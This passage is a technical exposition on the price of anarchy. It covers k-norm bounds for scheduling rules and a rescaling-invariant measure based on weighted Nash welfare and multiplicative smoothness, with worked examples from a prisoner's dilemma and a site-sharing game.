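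For k = 1 this is the sum of completion times, and as k grows it approaches the maximum completion time. In the example with four jobs, the ratio of equilibrium to optimum is 1 for k = 1, 1.05 for k = 2 and 1.24 for k = 10, and it approaches 4/3 as k grows.

The summation argument works for k-norms after a small change. A job that cannot lower its completion time cannot lower the k-th power of that time either. We can therefore add the inequalities for the k-th powers and look for constants with

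Σ_j C_j(s*_j, s_-j)^k ≤ λ Σ_j C_j(s*)^k + μ Σ_j C_j(s)^k.

The ratio of the k-norms is then at most (λ/(1 − μ))^(1/k). For the shortest-first rule, Cohen and colleagues prove this with μ = (k + 1)/(k + 2) and a λ that grows roughly like k^k. Taking the k-th root gives a bound of order k. In the conference version, Nguyen, Cohen and Dürr (2012) report that no rule can achieve a bound of lower order if it schedules each machine using only the processing times on that machine and leaves no idle time between jobs.

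Raising times to the k-th power preserves the equilibrium conditions for pure strategies, but not the conditions that compare average times when players randomise. A guaranteed time of 2 hours and an even chance of 1 or 3 hours have the same average, but their average squares are 4 and 5. The bound covers randomised play only if players themselves minimise the average k-th power of their time.

We can approximate the maximum by the k-norm with a large but finite k. The k-norm of n numbers is at least the largest of them and at most n^(1/k) times the largest. If k is log₂ n, that factor is 2. With n jobs, the shortest-first rule therefore keeps the longest completion time within a factor of order log n of the optimum. Cohen and colleagues also designed a rule called Balance, which guarantees a factor of order log m for m machines, however many jobs there are. It uses an exponent of about log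 m and discourages jobs from choosing machines on which they would take more than m times as long as on their fastest one. Applying the rule on one machine therefore requires information about how long each job would take on the others.

### Payoffs without a common unit

Even the sum of payoffs can be a questionable objective. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a player's payoffs represent that player's preferences between gambles. Multiplying them all by 3 leaves those preferences unchanged, so the equilibria stay the same, but the sum changes.

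The following prisoner's dilemma reproduces the figures in an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026). Both players receive 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 4 and the other receives 1. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives a total of 4, or 67% of the maximum of 6. If we multiply player 1's payoffs by 3, the equilibrium total becomes 8. The maximum becomes 13, reached when only player 1 defects, so the equilibrium now achieves 62% of the maximum.

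In June 2026, Shilov and colleagues proposed a measure that is unaffected by such rescaling. First, they measure each player's payoff as a gain over a baseline outcome in which nobody obtains anything, so that constants added to a player's payoffs cancel. They then multiply the gains instead of adding them:

N(s) = Π_1(s)^(p_1) · ... · Π_n(s)^(p_n),

where the gains Π_i(s) are positive and the weights p_i add up to 1. This is the weighted Nash welfare. With equal weights it is the geometric mean. Multiplying one player's gains by a constant multiplies N by the same factor in every profile, so the ratio between equilibrium and optimum stays the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, N is 2 at equilibrium and at most 3, or 67% on either scale.

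The matching condition replaces the mixed sum with a mixed product. A game is (Λ, λ)-multiplicatively smooth, with Λ ≥ 1 and 0 < λ ≤ 1, if for every two profiles s and s*

Π_1(s*_1, s_-1)^(p_1) · ... · Π_n(s*_n, s_-n)^(p_n) ≥ (1/Λ) · N(s*)^λ · N(s)^(1 − λ).

At a pure equilibrium, multiplying the players' inequalities shows that the left-hand side is at most N(s). Dividing by N(s)^(1 − λ) and taking the root gives

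N(s) ≥ N(s*)/Λ^(1/λ).

Taking logarithms turns this back into a sum of inequalities, one per player. The exponents λ and 1 − λ add up to 1, so rescaling a player's gains multiplies both sides by the same factor.

Suppose, for example, that n players with equal weights each choose a site, and the players at a site split its value v equally. Let x be the number of players at a site in equilibrium and y the number there in the optimum. A player who switches alone from the equilibrium to the site it uses in the optimum receives at least v/(x + y). Its payoff in the optimum is v/y, which is larger by a factor of at most 1 + x/y. The average of this factor over all players is at most 2, because each site contributes at most x + y to the total and each profile has n players. The geometric mean of the factors is no larger than their average, so the game is (2, 1)-multiplicatively smooth and every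 pure equilibrium has at least half the optimal N.

Suppose two players choose between sites worth 2 and 1. Both choosing the better site is an equilibrium, in which each receives 1. N is then 71% of its maximum, and the sum of payoffs is 67% of its maximum. But if we multiply player 1's payoffs by 100, the sum drops to 50.2% of its maximum.

More generally, Shilov and colleagues prove a guarantee of 1/2^p if payoffs fall no faster than 1/x^p. *Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing* (2020) had already obtained the corresponding factor of 2^p for costs. When λ = 1, the new guarantee also covers coarse correlated equilibria, provided that we measure welfare as the product of the players' average gains rather than the average of the product over profiles.

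The product still depends on the baseline. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the baseline were one unit worse for both players, the gains would be 3 at equilibrium and 4 under cooperation, and the fraction would rise from 67% to 75%. One player's gain close to zero also pulls N towards zero, however well the others do. If all payoffs are in hours or money, a planner who wants to know the total loss still needs the sum.
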